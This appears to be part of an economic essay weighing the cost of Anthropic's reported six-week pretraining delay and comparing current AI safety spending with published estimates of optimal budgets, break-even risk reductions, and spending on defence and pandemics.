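A company can also put time into safety by delaying a model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

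The delay will not appear in any safety budget. It costs Anthropic future revenue rather than cash, much as lockdowns cost countries output. To price it, one would need to know:

- how much later the new model will reach customers, which could be less than six weeks if later stages go faster
- how much more customers would have paid for it than for the current models, after the cost of serving them
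- whether Anthropic will catch up afterwards or release every later model late too
- what the reserved chips will do in the meantime

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay loses about $780 million of revenue. If it would have raised revenue by 45%, which was Anthropic's growth over that whole quarter, the loss is about $3.5 billion. If half of the extra revenue would have been spent on serving customers, the delay costs Anthropic between $0.4 billion and $1.7 billion, so one delay could cost as much as a year or more of safety computing.

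The cost to society differs from the cost to Anthropic. Some customers will switch to a rival's model, and the rival gains what Anthropic loses. But people who would have benefited from a better model also lose out, and Anthropic's accounts don't include that loss.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). This does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because Amodei's essay also proposed new laws that would slow rivals, and the share price was already volatile.

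The six-week delay appears to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how long such waits would put off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Lifland estimates the effect on two earlier milestones:

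| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

These estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, not just once. They all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

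On the illustrative figures above, the pretraining delay costs between $150 million and $700 million for each day it postpones dangerous capabilities. That would be poor value if postponement were the only aim. But Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for work on security and alignment, so a fair assessment would also have to count whatever risk that work removes.

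## The size of the gap between budgets and spending

Donors and governments are on course to spend $1 billion to $1.9 billion on AI safety in 2026. Anthropic's safety computing and staff may add $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion, and the other AI companies publish no comparable figures. A reasonable round total is $3 billion, though the true figure could be half or twice that. Most of this money is American, so we can compare it with estimates of what the United States should spend. US GDP is about $32 trillion, according to Fortune's *U.S. debt now equals the whole economy* (2026), so $3 billion is about 0.01% of it.

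| Estimate | Share of US GDP | Dollars a year | Multiple of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, consistent units | 0 | 0 | no gap |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | 0.003% | $1 billion | 0.3 |
| Invented programme with square-root returns | 0.04% | $12 billion | 4 |
| Jones's simple estimate, in Lashkari's version | 0.1% | $34 billion | 11 |
| Amount Jones calls "straightforward" to justify | 0.3% | $100 billion | 33 |
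| Jones's minimum for most scenarios | 1% | $320 billion | 107 |
| Jones's simple estimate, as published | 1.8% | $576 billion | 190 |
| Average of Jones's simulations, as published | 8.1% | $2.6 trillion | 860 |
| Jones's baseline, as published | 15.8% | $5.1 trillion | 1,700 |
| Growiec and Prettner's payment to remove a 10% risk | 61% | $19.5 trillion | 6,500 |

The first two rows show no shortfall. Donors and companies already spend about three times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, though the US government, which Shulman and Thornley wanted to pay for it, provides very little of the money.

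### What separates the estimates

The estimate rises from zero to $12 billion or $34 billion because of the assumption that the first dollars buy the most safety. Jones's baseline hardly allows for this effect.

The $576 billion estimate is 17 times the $34 billion estimate, although both use the same risk, value of life and elasticity of 0.01. A factor of ten comes from Jones's mismatch in units. The rest comes from applying a share of consumption to GDP, which is about 1.7 times as large as consumption.

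Jones's published baseline is even higher because its elasticity is 0.275. With consistent units, the risk would have to be 10% to justify the same budget.

The payment that Growiec and Prettner calculate is a willingness to pay (WTP), not a budget, so the 6,500 does not measure underspending.

### Is safety underfunded a thousandfold?

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* compared Jones's published results with world spending of "just over $100m" in 2024, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The post gives the best budget as 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but if 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion.

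The $100 million figure was too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million, and it left out what companies spend. Spending has also grown quickly since then. Compared with current spending of $3 billion, 1% of GDP is about 100 times as much and 8% is about 850 times as much. Without company spending, 8% of GDP is again more than 1,000 times the current total, but companies' safety research presumably reduces risk too.

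The larger problem is that the budget in the comparison is based on Jones's mismatched units. A thousandfold increase would mean spending $3 trillion a year, or 9.4% of GDP. With consistent units and Jones's other baseline inputs, that is the best budget if the risk of extinction within ten years is about 5.5%. Some AI researchers believe the risk is at least that high, so the claim could be right. But the post uses a 1% risk, for which the same formula gives a budget of zero.

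### A test that needs no model of spending

We can avoid most of these assumptions by asking how much a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost. The US had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to a Census Bureau estimate in FOX 29's *US population growth slowest since COVID-19 pandemic* (2026). At $10 million each, their lives are worth about $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 billion programme is therefore worth its cost if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 3.4 million.

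| Yearly spending for ten years | Expected American deaths it must prevent each year | Fall in each American's risk over the decade (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 300 | 0.0009 |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| 1% of GDP | 32,000 | 0.09 |
| 5% of GDP | 160,000 | 0.47 |
| 15.8% of GDP | 506,000 | 1.5 |

Shulman and Thornley cite a ten-year average of about 41,000 American road deaths a year. To be worth its cost, a safety budget of $10 billion a year would have to do as much good as preventing one in 41 of those deaths, and a budget of 1% of GDP would have to do as much good as preventing more than three-quarters of them.

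Even removing all of a 1% risk would be worth at most 10.7% of GDP a year, well below the 15.8% in Jones's published baseline.

Using the US Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life lowers these thresholds by about 30%. Jones's adjustment for a danger ten years away raises them by nearly half.

Whether a programme could pass the test depends on how much risk there is to remove. For each forecast of extinction or existential catastrophe discussed earlier, the next table shows the share of the risk a ten-year programme would have to remove to pass, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time.

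| Forecast | Risk per decade | $10 billion a year | $100 billion a year | 1% of GDP | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.016% | 19% | more than all | more than all | more than all |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% | 6% | 60% | more than all | more than all |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.39% | 0.8% | 8% | 24% | more than all |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | 0.51% | 0.6% | 6% | 18% | 91% |
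| Concerned experts, 2023 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 17% |

People who disagree strongly about the danger could therefore agree on spending $10 billion a year. By the superforecasters' estimate, this spending would have to remove about a seventeenth of the risk to be worthwhile, which is demanding but possible. By the same estimate, spending 1% of GDP could not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. Spending 5% of GDP could be worthwhile only under the two highest forecasts.

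A budget can pass the test even if most of it is wasted. If the first $10 billion a year lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a budget of 1% of GDP would pass even if the other $310 billion a year achieved nothing. An increase in spending therefore has to be justified by the additional risk reduction it would bring, and current funding has probably gone to many of the best projects already.

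Jones's elasticity of 0.01 gives an example of how this affects larger budgets. Take a risk of 1% at the current $3 billion a year:

| Increase in yearly spending | Extra cost over ten years | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| From $3 billion to $10 billion | $70 billion | about $410 billion |
| From $10 billion to $320 billion | $3.1 trillion | about $1.2 trillion |

The first increase is worth nearly six times its cost, while the second is worth less than half its cost. The case for the first is much stronger than the case for spending 1% of GDP, but it depends on an effect that nobody has measured. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, neither increase is worthwhile.

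### Which inputs matter most

The value of a safety programme is roughly the number of people it protects, times the value of each life, times the fall in risk. Doubling any of these doubles the value, so we can rank the inputs by how widely the plausible figures for each one vary.

| Input | Lower value of safety spending | Higher value of safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per decade | 0.016% (sceptics) | 2.8% (concerned experts) | 180 |
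| Cost of removing 0.01 percentage points of risk | $900 billion (Jones's baseline) | $8 billion (Shulman and Thornley's best guess) | 110 |
| Whose lives count | Americans alive today | Everyone alive today, plus a future generation of the same size | about 20 |
| When the danger comes | Spread over a century | All within ten years | about 10 |
| Value of a statistical life | $6.6 million | $21.5 million | 3 |

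The ratios for risk and effectiveness are so close that it is uncertain which is larger. They also overlap, since a programme can remove more percentage points when there is more risk to remove. The ratio for whose lives count has no upper limit if we include every person who might ever live.

Jones's results make the value of life look much more important than this because he varies the risk by only a factor of four, while forecasters' estimates of it differ by far more. He varies the value of life by a factor of three, which is about how much economists' estimates differ. The best share of GDP then ranges from 8.3% to 20.2%, almost as wide as the 8.3% to 23.2% he gets from varying the risk.

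Better estimates of the value of life would therefore do little to settle the size of the gap. For example, replacing Jones's $10 million with the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million raises the value of the first dollar of spending in his baseline from 42 cents to 60 cents. Without his adjustment for delay, it rises from 62 cents to 88 cents. All four values are below a dollar, so the best budget is zero in each case.

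### One country's interest and the world's

The United States receives only about 15% of the value of what it spends on AI safety, because the world's total WTP is six or seven times its own. The best budget for the world is larger than the best budget for the United States, and how much larger depends on how quickly returns fall:

| Assumption about returns, at a 1% risk | Best yearly budget for Americans alone | Best yearly budget for the world | Multiples of $3 billion |
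|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.01 | $34 billion | about $220 billion | 11 and 74 |
| Square-root returns | $12 billion | about $490 billion | 4 and 160 |

With an elasticity of 0.01, the best budget rises in proportion to the value of safety, so it becomes 6.5 times as large. With square-root returns, it rises with the square of that value, so it becomes about 42 times as large. The square-root figures come from the invented programme whose first $1 trillion lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, so only the comparison between them matters.

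A gap of 4 to 11 times current spending would be a mistake by America's own standards, because Americans would be better off closing it even without help from other countries. The rest of the gap, up to 74 or 160 times current spending, is a failure of cooperation between countries.

Smaller countries have even less reason to act alone. Suppose Britons would together pay a tenth of what Americans would pay for safety. Once the United States has spent the amount that is best for itself, an extra dollar buys safety worth a dollar to Americans and ten cents to Britons. A self-interested Britain would then contribute nothing. But Britain funds one of the largest government testing programmes, so countries evidently have other reasons to spend, such as wanting their own experts.

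In Gilson's article, Jones suggests controlling advanced AI through international agreements and institutions, as countries have done with nuclear weapons. He thinks this may be harder for AI because far more people could cause a disaster. Agreements to share costs could close part of the funding gap, but would not by themselves stop companies or governments from taking risks.

### Spending on other large risks

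The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, which is roughly 3% of GDP and more than 300 times the estimated spending on AI safety. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* that the Trump administration has asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, nearly 50% more than the current level. Officials now expect closer to $1.1 trillion. Even that smaller increase would be up to $100 billion, about the amount Jones considers straightforward to justify spending on reducing AI risk.

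The comparison shows that the country could afford a much larger safety budget, but not that it should have one, because defence spending protects territory, trade and allies as well as lives, and its size also reflects politics.

Preparing for pandemics is a closer comparison, because it also aims to prevent rare disasters that could kill very many people. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for this, or nearly $18 billion a year. That is about six times what donors, governments and companies now spend on AI safety, though the request is several years old and doesn't measure current spending on pandemics.
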